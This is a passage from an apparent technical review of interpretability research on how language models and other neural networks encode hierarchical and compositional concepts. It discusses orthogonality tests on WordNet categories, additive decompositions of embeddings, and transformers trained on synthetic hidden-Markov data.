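The animal vector is (2, 0, 0), which has a dot product of 4 with all four animal tokens and 0 with the roses. The mammal vector is (2, 2, 0), which has a dot product of 8 with the dogs and 0 with everything else. Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives (0, 2, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector.

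The animals differ only along the second and third axes, so that plane is their class subspace. The animal vector is perpendicular to the plane because it represents what all animals share. The two dog tokens differ only along the third axis, so their subspace lies inside the animals' subspace. It is also the same as the roses' subspace, as expected under the compositional answer for a property like plural.

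No plant varies along the second axis, however. More generally in the theory, the difference between the mammal and bird vectors has a dot product of zero with every token that is neither a mammal nor a bird. Park and colleagues' geometry is therefore compositional for properties that cut across categories, but close to atomic for distinctions within a category.

### Tests on the WordNet hierarchy

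Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which favours a direction where the members' values are similar and far from zero. They fitted the vector to 70 percent of the category's words and projected the rest onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the embeddings among the words, the held-out members also averaged close to 0.

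They also computed how adding a direction changes the log-odds between pairs of tokens. The ranges are standard deviations across pairs.

| Direction added | Change in the same contrast | Change in a narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

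The average effects on the narrower contrasts are small, as predicted. But the theory requires that *no* pair change, and a standard deviation of 1.22 is almost a quarter of the intended effect in the first row. These vectors were also fitted to all the words in each category, including the test words.

The main test of hierarchy is the cosine between a parent category's vector and the step from parent to child. This cosine was close to zero for most noun and verb categories in Gemma-2B, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, but only with whitening. The method applies only to the final layer and to single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) therefore develops another method for cases like "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player". This method learns a linear map from the child's activation in an earlier layer to the parent's in a later one.

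### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results are trivial in a high-dimensional space. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five invented categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. An earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, gives examples such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots showed the same right angles and polytopes as those for animals, and so did plots made with random, untrained token vectors.

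Whitening is part of the explanation, because it pushes token vectors towards right angles with each other. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, a to f, in a six-dimensional space where whitening makes them exactly orthogonal. They call a, b and c "bleggs", and a alone a "lant". If each vector has length 1, the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The blegg vector's dot product with the lant vector is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The step from blegg to lant is therefore at right angles to blegg, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c, which gives −2 instead of 0. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires, and with it the example works.)

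Real vocabularies have more tokens than the embedding space has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors orthogonal. But random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of only about 0.02, so the argument still holds approximately.

The objection is decisive for the polytopes, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so four arbitrary categories will almost always form one. The size of the shape may be more informative. A commenter on the earlier version drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. Unrelated vectors have a short average because they largely cancel, while the members of a real category share something that remains after averaging.

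### Controls for the right angles

Park replied that the original experiments had lacked baselines and that a revised version of the paper included them. One baseline replaces the true parent with a random category, which moves the cosine far from zero. This is expected, because if two vectors of equal length are at right angles, the step from one to the other has a cosine of −0.71 with the first. The tendency of random vectors to be orthogonal therefore can't by itself explain a cosine near zero, which also requires the child's tokens to be among the parent's.

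The second baseline shuffles the token vectors but keeps the category lists. The cosines stayed near zero, which confirms that set inclusion is enough to produce the right angles, as in the blegg example. Park and colleagues then broke the inclusion by estimating each category from a separate random 70 percent of its words. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, but those for the shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2. This is close to the −0.24 expected from averaging the sampled words when tokens are orthogonal and the child has half of its parent's words.

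Golechha and colleagues also objected that the vectors for joy and sadness looked orthogonal, when opposites should point in opposite directions. Park answered that their plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy, and found a cosine of 0.22 between the two. The theory also doesn't require opposites to have opposite vectors. The sadness vector separates sad words from all other words, so words for joy should have a projection of zero onto it, just like words for furniture.

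The split-sample control is good evidence that the right angles in trained models don't come from set inclusion alone. But it doesn't show that the model represents the narrower category as a unit. If the animal vector is equally strong in all animals, the average of any large group of animals, such as those whose names begin with "c", will have about the same projection onto it, so the group should pass the test too. A control with arbitrary subsets of real categories would show how much the WordNet subcategories add.

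The right angles also don't require a mechanism dedicated to hierarchy. Nava and Wyart applied the same test to vectors computed only from their fitted rule for co-occurrence. The cosines were again close to zero, though not exactly zero even without noise.

### Embeddings trained to be nested

Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, build containment into the training. They represent each concept by a subspace instead of a single vector, so that "dog" can lie inside "animal". The columns of a matrix X span the subspace. Since a number of dimensions can't change gradually during training, they use a soft version of the projection onto it:

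P = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

This gives each direction a weight of σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is its singular value in X and λ is a small constant. The weights lie between 0 and 1, and their sum, the trace Tr(P), serves as the number of dimensions. The score for concept i lying inside concept j is

inclusion of i in j = Tr(PᵢPⱼ) / Tr(Pᵢ)

For ordinary projections, this equals the containment of i in j when i varies equally in all its directions.

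In one experiment, Moreira and colleagues trained the subspaces to reproduce WordNet's noun hierarchy. More general nouns got more dimensions, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between a noun's dimension and its level in the hierarchy. The inclusion scores also correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of how far one noun is a kind of another, compared with 0.51 for an earlier method based on curved space. However, Moreira and colleagues used a 128 by 128 matrix for each concept, while the earlier method used only five numbers.

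If dogs lie exactly inside mammals and mammals exactly inside animals, dogs must lie inside animals. Approximate containment doesn't guarantee this. In another experiment, Moreira and colleagues trained only on direct links in WordNet, and the inclusion scores predicted indirect links poorly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 53 out of 100. Adding a tenth of the indirect links to the training data raised the F1 score to 94. One likely reason is that the training only required inclusion scores above a threshold, and small shortfalls add up. For example, if each line in a plane is turned 18.4 degrees from the one before, neighbouring lines have a containment of 0.9, but lines two steps apart have 0.64 and lines three steps apart have 0.32.

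These subspaces show that a model can learn nested concepts when its training data contain the hierarchy and its loss rewards alignment between related concepts. They are not evidence that a model trained to predict text arranges its embeddings this way, but they could be used to test a method of measuring containment.

The nesting also seems to run in the opposite direction from Park and colleagues' geometry, where moving from "animal" to "mammal" adds a direction. In Moreira and colleagues' embeddings, a narrower concept has fewer dimensions. Park and colleagues' directions describe what members of a class share, while Moreira and colleagues' dimensions describe how members vary. In the six-token example, all animals share the value of one coordinate and vary in two, while the dogs share the values of two and vary in one.

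## Testing whether a representation is a sum of shared parts

Two classes can vary in exactly the same directions without having any parts in common. Suppose a model stores coloured shapes as pairs of numbers:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Blue | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Red things differ from each other only in the second number, as do blue things, so the two class subspaces have an overlap of 1. But going from circle to square lowers the second number for red things and raises it for blue things, so no direction stands for "square". A more direct test checks whether the step from circle to square is the same in both colours. The test needs items that combine two known properties, such as colour and shape, or language and part of speech.

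### Splitting each vector into terms

If every combination of colour and shape occurs once, each vector can be written as

vector = mean + colour term + shape term + interaction

The mean is the average of all the vectors. The colour term for red is the average of the red things minus the mean, and the shape term for circles is the average of the circles minus the mean. The interaction term is what remains of a vector after subtracting the mean, its colour term and its shape term. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any number of properties. For "woman", "man", "queen" and "king", the interaction term of "woman" is a quarter of (woman − man − queen + king). It is zero exactly when the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen".

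The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is likewise the sum of the average squared lengths of the colour, shape and interaction terms. This holds even if the colour and shape terms are not at right angles, because their dot products sum to zero over the full set of combinations.

Here is the red circle in two of Thorpe's codes, cut down to two colours and two shapes:

| | Compositional code | Local code |
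|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Mean | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
| Colour term | (½, −½, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼) |
| Shape term | (0, 0, ½, −½) | (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼) |
| Interaction | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (¼, −¼, −¼, ¼) |

The compositional code has no interaction. In the local code, which is atomic, the three terms have equal length, so the interaction accounts for a third of the variance. The other two thirds are additive, even though no two items share a neuron. In the example at the start of this section, half the variance is additive.

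### The score of an atomic code

The additive share of an atomic code depends on the number of combinations. Suppose there are n colours and m shapes, and each of the nm items has a neuron of its own. Every vector has squared length 1 and their mean has squared length 1/nm, so the total variance is 1 − 1/nm. The average of the m items of one colour has squared length 1/m, so the colour terms hold 1/m − 1/nm, or (n − 1)/nm. By the same reasoning, the shape terms hold (m − 1)/nm. Dividing by the total gives

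additive share = (n + m − 2) / (nm − 1)

The formula also gives the exact average additive share when any nm vectors are randomly assigned to the combinations, even if a few directions dominate the vectors. Individual assignments can differ a lot from this average, so it helps to shuffle the real vectors to see the spread. For Thorpe's sixteen coloured shapes, the baseline is 40 percent. Although the dense code's class subspaces overlap by two thirds or more, it averages 40 percent over random assignments, just like the local code.

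| Combinations | Additive share of unrelated vectors |
|---|---|
| 2 colours, 2 shapes | 67% |
| 4 colours, 4 shapes | 40% |
| 10 languages, 6 parts of speech | 24% |
| 500 nouns, singular and plural | 50% |

In the last row, nearly all of the 50 percent comes from the 500 noun terms, so the total is little help in judging whether the plural is a shared part. A more informative test is to remove one property's terms and measure how much of the remaining variance belongs to the other property. If the vectors are unrelated, the shape terms account for 1/n of the variance that remains after the colour terms are removed, where n is the number of colours. Similarly, the singular–plural terms should account for only 1/500 by chance once the noun terms are removed, so even 10 percent would be strong evidence for a common plural direction.

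This second share is also less distorted by a dominant property. If the first numbers in the opening example were 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, the additive share would be 99 percent, but the shape terms would still explain none of the variance that remains after removing colour. For token classes, the second share measures how much of the variation within each class takes the same form in every class.

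A combination like "French noun" covers many tokens, so each vector in the analysis is an average. With ten languages and six parts of speech, 76 percent of the sampling error in these averages looks like interaction between language and part of speech. Applying Houghton and colleagues' split-half correction to two halves of the tokens removes this bias.

### Captions in a vision-language model

Trager, Perera and colleagues (*Linear Spaces of Meanings*, 2023) looked for additive structure in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They took the vectors that CLIP's text encoder gives to captions of the form "an image of a [adjective] [object]". One set of captions combined 115 adjectives with 245 objects, and another combined 16 attributes with 12 types of shoe. They approximated each caption's vector by the mean plus one term for the adjective and one for the object. They call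 these terms "ideal words" because the terms differ from the vectors CLIP gives to the words on their own.

They also ran the analysis on a text encoder with random, untrained weights.

| Captions | Encoder | Error of the additive fit | Average squared distance between captions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives and objects | Trained | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Adjectives and objects | Random | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
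| Shoes | Trained | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Shoes | Random | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Trager and colleagues concluded from the random encoder's small errors that embeddings are already compositional before training. But the random encoder's vectors also lie much closer together, and its errors are larger than the trained encoder's relative to that spread. These ratios are only a rough guide. The average squared distance between two vectors is about twice their variance, so the ratio should never exceed a half, and the 0.71 suggests that the two columns are measured slightly differently.

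In their plots, captions such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue house" formed roughly parallel edges even in the random encoder, because captions that share a property also share words. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", or for countries and their capitals, the pattern appeared only in the trained encoder. Additive structure in a phrase's activations may therefore come only from repeated words. Token embeddings don't have this problem, because each starts as a separate random vector. Before training, their additive share should on average equal the baseline for unrelated vectors.

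Trager and colleagues also tested whether the interaction matters for classifying images. CLIP chose the right adjective and object for 7.7 percent of images when each of the 28,175 combinations had its own vector, and for 11.5 percent when it used 360 ideal words instead. For images of shoes, using ideal words lowered accuracy from 12.4 to 10.8 percent. The interaction therefore contributed little to this task, although accuracy was low throughout.

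### What an interaction means for next-token scores

For the vectors that score next tokens, the interaction has a direct meaning in terms of probabilities. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the model's activation, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds between the tokens. The dot product of the activation with woman − man − queen + king is therefore

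log [P(woman) / P(man)] − log [P(queen) / P(king)]

If the activations cover all directions, the interaction is zero exactly when the odds of "woman" against "man" equal the odds of "queen" against "king" in every context. This condition can't hold exactly in English, because in a report of a chess game the odds of "queen" against "king" depend on the position on the board and have little to do with sex.

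Trager and colleagues' general result (2024) is that interaction terms vanish when the properties of the next token are independent of each other in every context. This applies to input embeddings only if they share a matrix with the output embeddings. They tested a related result for inputs by training a small transformer to predict one number from two others. All three numbers ranged from 1 to 10, and the two input numbers were independent given the number to be predicted.

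The researchers measured the interaction in the transformer's activations under three conditions. When the two properties matched the two input tokens, the activations were roughly additive throughout training. When the researchers scrambled the pairs so that neither property corresponded to a single token, the additive structure was absent at first but emerged during training. When the data had no independent properties, the activations were roughly additive at first, but training destroyed the structure. Comparing a model before and after training can therefore separate structure it learned from structure that comes from its input format.

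### When generalisation requires shared parts

A theorem by Uselis and colleagues gives conditions under which a model that recognises familiar properties in new combinations must have shared parts. Each property has two values, and a linear classifier for each property learns from only some of the combinations. The permitted training sets are either all sets containing half the combinations plus one, or all sets containing one combination plus those that differ from it in a single property. Whichever permitted set they learn from, the classifiers must be right about every combination and give the same probabilities. Training must use gradient descent with the standard cross-entropy loss, which leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes.

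For example, with two colours and two shapes, the training set might contain the red circle, the red square and the blue circle. The blue circle is then the only blue item, so the colour boundary lies halfway along the shortest line from it to the red side, and the blue circle sits exactly on the margin. Each of the four items is the only one of its colour in some permitted training set. The boundary must be the same for all these sets, so every item sits exactly on the colour margin, and all red items get the same colour score. By the same reasoning, all circles get the same shape score.

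The shortest step from the blue circle to the red side ends somewhere on the line between the red circle and the red square, so it either leaves the shape score unchanged or moves it towards "square". If the training set instead contains the blue circle, the blue square and the red circle, the same step must start somewhere between the two blue items and end at the red circle, so it can only leave the shape score unchanged or move it towards "circle". Both can be true only if the step doesn't change the shape score, which means that it leads from the blue circle exactly to the red circle.

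By the same reasoning, this step leads from the blue square to the red square, so the interaction is zero. The step is at right angles to the one from circle to square because it leaves the shape score unchanged. Uselis and colleagues also proved the reverse, that if the parts are additive and at right angles, classifiers trained on any permitted set will generalise to all combinations.

Requiring identical probabilities from every training set is a strong condition, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. Without it, linear classifiers can be perfect even when the additive parts explain little of the variance. In one of the examples Uselis and colleagues constructed, those parts explained only 32 percent.

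The theorem also gives less reason to expect shared parts in token embeddings than in activations. A model usually sees every token in its vocabulary during training, so it can learn a separate vector for each combination of properties that a single token expresses. It can't do this for all the phrases and sentences it may encounter.

### How many dimensions each property needs

Perfect linear classification needs at least as many dimensions as there are properties. Three yes-or-no properties, for example, have eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions aren't enough. The number of values each property can take doesn't affect this minimum, since ten sizes can lie along a single line, so two dimensions could be enough for ten languages and six parts of speech. If the representation is additive, the averages for the 60 combinations of language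 and part of speech vary in at most 14 dimensions, whereas unrelated averages could vary in 59.

Uselis and colleagues measured how many dimensions each property takes up in image models, including CLIP and DINO, a family of models trained on images without labels. For each value of a property, such as one size, they averaged the vectors of all images with that value. They then counted the principal directions that hold 95 percent of the variation among these averages. Properties with an order, such as size and position, needed at most four directions and often one or two. In one CLIP-type model, six sizes lay almost on a line, and orientations formed a curve in a plane. Categories such as the type of animal needed more directions, perhaps because they are combinations of simpler attributes.

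### How well image models fit

The additive terms explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance in the trained image models, and 12 to 42 percent in a randomly initialised one. The steps for different properties had an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in the random model. The steps were therefore closer to perpendicular in the trained models, but unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would average only about 0.03.

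Before computing the additive share, Uselis and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that no direction dominated. In one of their illustrations, the vectors contain no information about the second property, yet the additive share is 99 percent before rescaling and 56 percent after. They also kept only the directions used by linear probes for the labelled properties, to exclude other information about the images.

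Projecting representations onto the probes' directions can hide an interaction. In the local code with two colours and two shapes, the best probes have weights (1, 1, −1, −1) for colour and (1, −1, 1, −1) for shape. The interaction lies along (1, −1, −1, 1), at right angles to both, so the projection removes it and raises the additive share from two thirds to 100 percent. The risk is smaller for the image models, which had at most 1,280 dimensions and tens of thousands of combinations. With 60 combinations of language and part of speech in a space of 4,096 dimensions, an atomic code could be mistaken for a compositional one. Computing the share without the projection avoids the problem.

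Models with a higher additive share also identified properties more accurately in unseen combinations. This agrees with the theorem, but the same probes determined both the accuracy and the directions used to compute the share. Poorly trained probes could lower both figures and so account for part of the correlation.

### When the test misleads

A model can have shared parts and still show a large interaction. When the image generator Stable Diffusion received the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green". Trager and colleagues replaced the caption's vector with a sum of ideal words, averaged over several colours and objects, and the generator produced houses that were green. They also found larger interactions in sets of phrases that included idioms, such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple", than in sets of ordinary phrases. Single tokens have similar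 exceptions, such as "glasses", which is formally the plural of "glass" but usually means spectacles. A few such words can account for much of the interaction, so it helps to list the items with the largest interaction terms before rejecting the compositional answer.

Scaling vectors to length 1 can also create an interaction. The vectors (1, 0), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 2) form a rectangle, so they are perfectly additive. After scaling, about 8 percent of their variance is interaction. The test should also be run on the original vectors.

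Unequal numbers of items per combination distort the averages. Suppose a sample from a compositional code contains nine red circles, one red square, one blue circle and nine blue squares. The red average then comes mostly from circles, and the blue average mostly from squares. If the true colour and shape steps have equal length and are at right angles, the steps computed from these averages have a cosine of 0.98 instead of 0.

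Regression solves this by fitting all the terms at once. Uselis and colleagues used it for 3,243 images, each labelled with one of 80 adjectives and one of 80 nouns, where many pairs had no images. However, missing combinations raise the baseline. With N filled combinations, unrelated vectors have an average additive share of (n + m − 2)/(N − 1), provided the filled combinations are connected well enough to determine all the terms. If only 20 of the 60 combinations of language and part of speech are filled, the baseline rises from 24 to 74 percent. With 15 it can reach 100 percent, which makes the test useless.

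Regression can't separate properties that always occur together. In a sample of French, Greek and Russian tokens, each language has its own alphabet, so the language term includes the alphabet's effect. A high additive share would show that nouns and verbs have something about the language in common, but that might be only the alphabet. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a researcher could use it to vary the alphabet while keeping the language the same.

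When two properties are correlated in text, a model may place their directions at an angle other than 90 degrees, as the toy networks did with correlated features when space was short. The two subspaces then overlap, but the interaction can still be zero, because a sum of shared parts doesn't require right angles.

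## Experiments in which the hidden parts are known

Any test for shared parts depends on the researcher guessing what the parts are. Nobody knows the parts of real text, so a large interaction may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong properties. Shai and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial text from five hidden parts they designed, then training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict it. The transformers learned to represent each part in a few dimensions of its own, nearly at right angles to the others, as the compositional answer predicts. It is much less certain that large models do the same with language.

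### How the hidden parts produce tokens

Three of the five parts are hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few states and emit symbols that depend on the state. An observer sees only the symbols. All three follow a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its resulting state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2.

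To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer needs only the probability of each state given the symbols so far. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities the *predictive vector*. For Mess3 it starts at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). If the first symbol is 0, it becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second 0 changes it to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a 1 would change it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The three numbers always add to 1, so the predictive vector varies in only two dimensions.

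The other two parts follow the Bloch Walk process, which has four symbols. No finite-state hidden Markov model can generate it, but it can be generated by a generalised hidden Markov model, whose internal numbers need not be probabilities. Its predictive vector also varies in two dimensions.

At each step, the five symbols together determine one token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. Token 347, for example, stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, and token 348 stands for 0, 2, 2, 0 and 3. These tokens share their last three symbols, but the model receives only the token numbers, as arbitrary labels, so it can learn the five parts only from the order in which tokens occur.

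### Why one form needs 242 dimensions and the other 10

A joint representation stores a probability for every combination of hidden states. Five parts with three dimensions each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The 243 numbers add up to 1, so they vary in 242 dimensions. A factored representation stores the five predictive vectors separately, in subspaces at right angles to each other, and needs only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. For parts with d₁, …, d_N dimensions, the two counts are

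joint = d₁ × … × d_N − 1

factored = (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

The smallest example has two parts with two states each. One part is in its first state with probability p, and the other is in its first state with probability q. The factored form stores p and q. The joint form stores the four products pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q), which vary in three dimensions because pq can't be written as a function of p plus a function of q. Both forms contain the same information, but only the joint form has the interaction term pq.

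The factored form is sufficient only if the parts are *conditionally independent*, which means that after seeing a token, the observer can update each part's predictive vector without considering the others. Five processes that run independently meet this condition.

Linear probes can't distinguish the two forms, because a weighted sum also recovers each part's probabilities from the joint form, as in pq + p(1 − q) = p. Shai and colleagues recovered the predictive vectors of all five parts from the trained model's activations, but they treat this only as evidence that the information is present. To find out which form the model used, they counted dimensions and measured angles.

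### What the transformers learned

The main model had four layers and 120-dimensional activations, and it read sequences of eight tokens. Shai and colleagues counted the principal directions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in its activations. By this criterion, the factored form needs 10 directions. The joint form needs 135 rather than its full 242, because many of its dimensions hold little variation. The model used about 100 directions before training, dropped below 10 early in training, and then settled at 11.

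An activation of 120 numbers is too small to hold the joint form, so this model could not have learned it in full. Models with activations of 480 numbers give stronger evidence, because they had plenty of room for the joint form and still learned the factored form. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

To find the subspace of a single part, Shai and colleagues used a method called *vary-one analysis*. They fixed the symbols of four parts, let the fifth vary, and subtracted the average activation to remove the contribution of the fixed parts. They repeated this for many settings of the fixed parts, pooled the activations, and ran principal component analysis. The leading directions form the subspace of the part that varied. The method requires parts that can vary independently of one another.

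The five parts needed a total of 14 directions to reach 95 percent when counted separately, and 12 when pooled. The two Bloch Walk parts spread over as many as four directions each, which would explain why the separate counts add up to more than 10. Before training, each part alone used about as many directions as all five together. Random embeddings should produce this result, because changing any one symbol replaces the token's vector with an unrelated one.

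Dimension counts that add up do not show that the parts are at right angles, although Shai and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Two lines that meet at 30 degrees also span two dimensions. Their direct measurement of overlap is better evidence. The overlap fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of parts, but only in the top two directions of each part. The remaining directions hold little of the variation, so the result fits the prediction of one plane per part. A researcher who kept ten directions per part might have missed the separation.

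### Factoring in the embedding matrix

The result most relevant to token classes is that the trained embedding matrix had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, so the 432 embeddings varied in about 12 directions. This is the number expected if each embedding is a sum of one vector per part. Three symbols can differ in two dimensions and four symbols in three, which gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12. The prediction for activations is 10 because they represent beliefs about hidden states, while the embeddings represent the symbols themselves. Different pairs of principal directions separated the tokens by the symbols of different parts. None of this structure existed before training.

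Every token appeared in training often enough for the model to learn an unrelated vector for each, using all 120 dimensions, but the learned vectors were made of shared parts.

Shai and colleagues did not measure the overlap between token classes, but it follows from their result if the factoring is exact. Take all tokens whose first symbol is 1. They vary in the 10 dimensions of the other four parts. Here is how four other classes would compare with this class:

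| Class | Tokens | Dimensions | Overlap with tokens whose first symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First symbol is 0 | 144 | 10 | 1 |
| Fifth symbol is 0 | 108 | 9 | 0.78 |
| First and second symbols are 0 | 48 | 8 | 1 |
| Fourth and fifth symbols are 0 | 27 | 6 | 0.67 |

The subspace of the 48-token class lies entirely inside that of a class three times its size, although they share no tokens. Chance overlap would be 0.08. But the smallest class has the lowest overlap, so size alone doesn't determine overlap. A small class's subspace lies inside a large one's if the large class varies in every property in which the small class varies.

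Unlike in a real vocabulary, all 432 tokens are equally frequent, and each occurs several hundred times in every training step, so the experiment provides no evidence about rare classes. Every combination of symbols also has its own token, whereas many combinations of properties in a real vocabulary have no single token. In real words, a property such as "French" also doesn't change the rest of the meaning in the same way each time.

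### When factoring makes predictions worse

The parts need not be independent. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged them in a chain, so that the rules of later parts depended on the symbols of earlier ones. The parts were still conditionally independent, and the model again needed about 10 dimensions.

They also tested what happens when the factored form loses information. They replaced a share ε of all tokens with random ones, without marking which ones they had replaced. This makes beliefs about the parts depend on each other. Suppose there are two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every token shows both bits, but half of all tokens are random replacements. After the token "0, 0", the correct beliefs differ from those that the factored form can express:

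| Hidden bits | Correct probability | Product of the separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

If the first bit is 0, the token was probably genuine, and the second bit has an 83 percent chance of being 0. If the first bit is 1, the token must have been a replacement, and that chance is only 50 percent. The factored form stores 75 percent in both cases.

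Shai and colleagues trained models with noise levels ε from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With ε up to 0.05, they stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, they later spread into more dimensions, and the predictions improved. Even at the highest noise levels, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored form than the joint one.

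They conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, even at the expense of accuracy. The order of events also has a more general explanation. Separate beliefs about each part probably provide most of the improvement in prediction, and the dependencies between parts add only a little. Any network that learns the most useful things first would then pass through a factored stage, even if it had no bias towards factoring. Training on a process in which the dependencies improved prediction more than the separate beliefs did would distinguish the two explanations.

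Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time, also tended to factor, but less strongly. How cleanly they factored depended on their type and size. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed 10 dimensions, as the transformer did, but one with 64 units needed about 16. An LSTM with 32 units, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, spread over more dimensions than the simple network of that size. A simple network with 256 units had room for the joint form, but its variance was still distributed more like the factored form.

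### Parts that take turns

The five parts are all active at every step, like the language and the part of speech of a word. Other properties exclude each other, such as the language of a document, which is usually either French or Finnish throughout. Ray, Riechers and Shai studied this case in *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, using two Mess3 processes, only one of which generates each sequence. The two processes use the same three tokens but follow different probabilities.

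An observer then has to work out which process is active as well as which state it is in. The optimal belief is a list of six probabilities, three for each process, which varies in five dimensions. The three probabilities for a process shrink towards zero as evidence against that process grows. Ray and colleagues used a linear map to recover these beliefs almost perfectly from a trained transformer (R² of 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network).

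Separate blocks resemble the atomic answer, which would need 199 dimensions if ten languages each had 20 grammatical states of their own. If the languages had exactly the same grammar and differed only in their words, language and grammatical state would be conditionally independent parts, and 9 + 19 = 28 dimensions would be enough. Real languages are somewhere in between, so the theory doesn't determine whether French nouns and Finnish nouns should have separate directions. The experiment doesn't settle this either, because the linear map doesn't show whether the blocks are at right angles.

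Ray and colleagues add that such geometry appears most cleanly when the network's initial weights are small. The bias towards low-dimensional forms may therefore depend partly on the training setup.

### How far the results extend to language models

Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that large models factor too, because the advantage of factoring grows so quickly with the number of parts. Eight parts with three states each already have 6,561 combinations, more than the 4,096 dimensions of many language models. Such a shortage of dimensions rules out the full joint form, but a model need not factor fully. It could leave out combinations that hardly ever occur, or store some combinations separately and build the rest from shared parts. It is also unclear whether language consists of conditionally independent parts.

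*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more realistic text with one known hidden part. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed the model's activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged on an imaginary ring, and the active one occasionally changed to one of its two neighbours. A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on this text, learned to track the active direction. A linear probe of the transformer's activations matched the optimal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the correct direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal observer.

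A model could achieve much of this success without learning the ring. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Since Jerpelea planted only one part, the experiment also can't show whether a model would keep it separate from other parts. It does suggest that models can pick up a faint hidden variable in otherwise ordinary text.

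The closest test in existing language models is by Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote documents of short sentences that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. The two hidden parts were counters, one for the number of sentences since the last language switch and one for the number since the last topic change. They examined ten models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each counter, they averaged the activations for each of its three values and took the plane through the three averages.

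They then removed one plane from the activations and trained a new decoder on what remained. The table shows how much of the decoder's advantage over guessing disappeared.

| Plane removed | Loss for the language counter | Loss for the topic counter |
|---|---|---|
| Language plane | 84% | 2.8% |
| Topic plane | 1.6% | 57% |

The averages for the nine combinations of values were also close to additive. Interaction accounted for 10 percent of their variance, and sampling error alone would produce about 5 percent. Shuffling the labels raised the interaction share to about 50 percent, the share expected for unrelated vectors when each property has three values.

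However, the planes were not at right angles. The smaller angle between them averaged 54 degrees, while unrelated planes in the same space were about 80 degrees apart. Part of the overlap may be a common code for how recently something changed. A single plane that Zhang and Marin-Llobet fitted to six kinds of event together recovered 78.5 percent of the signal in the planes for the individual events. These models therefore combined parts roughly by addition, but the parts shared directions, unlike those in the small transformers of Shai and colleagues. Removing one counter's plane can leave the other counter almost intact despite the overlap, because enough information about the other counter remains elsewhere.

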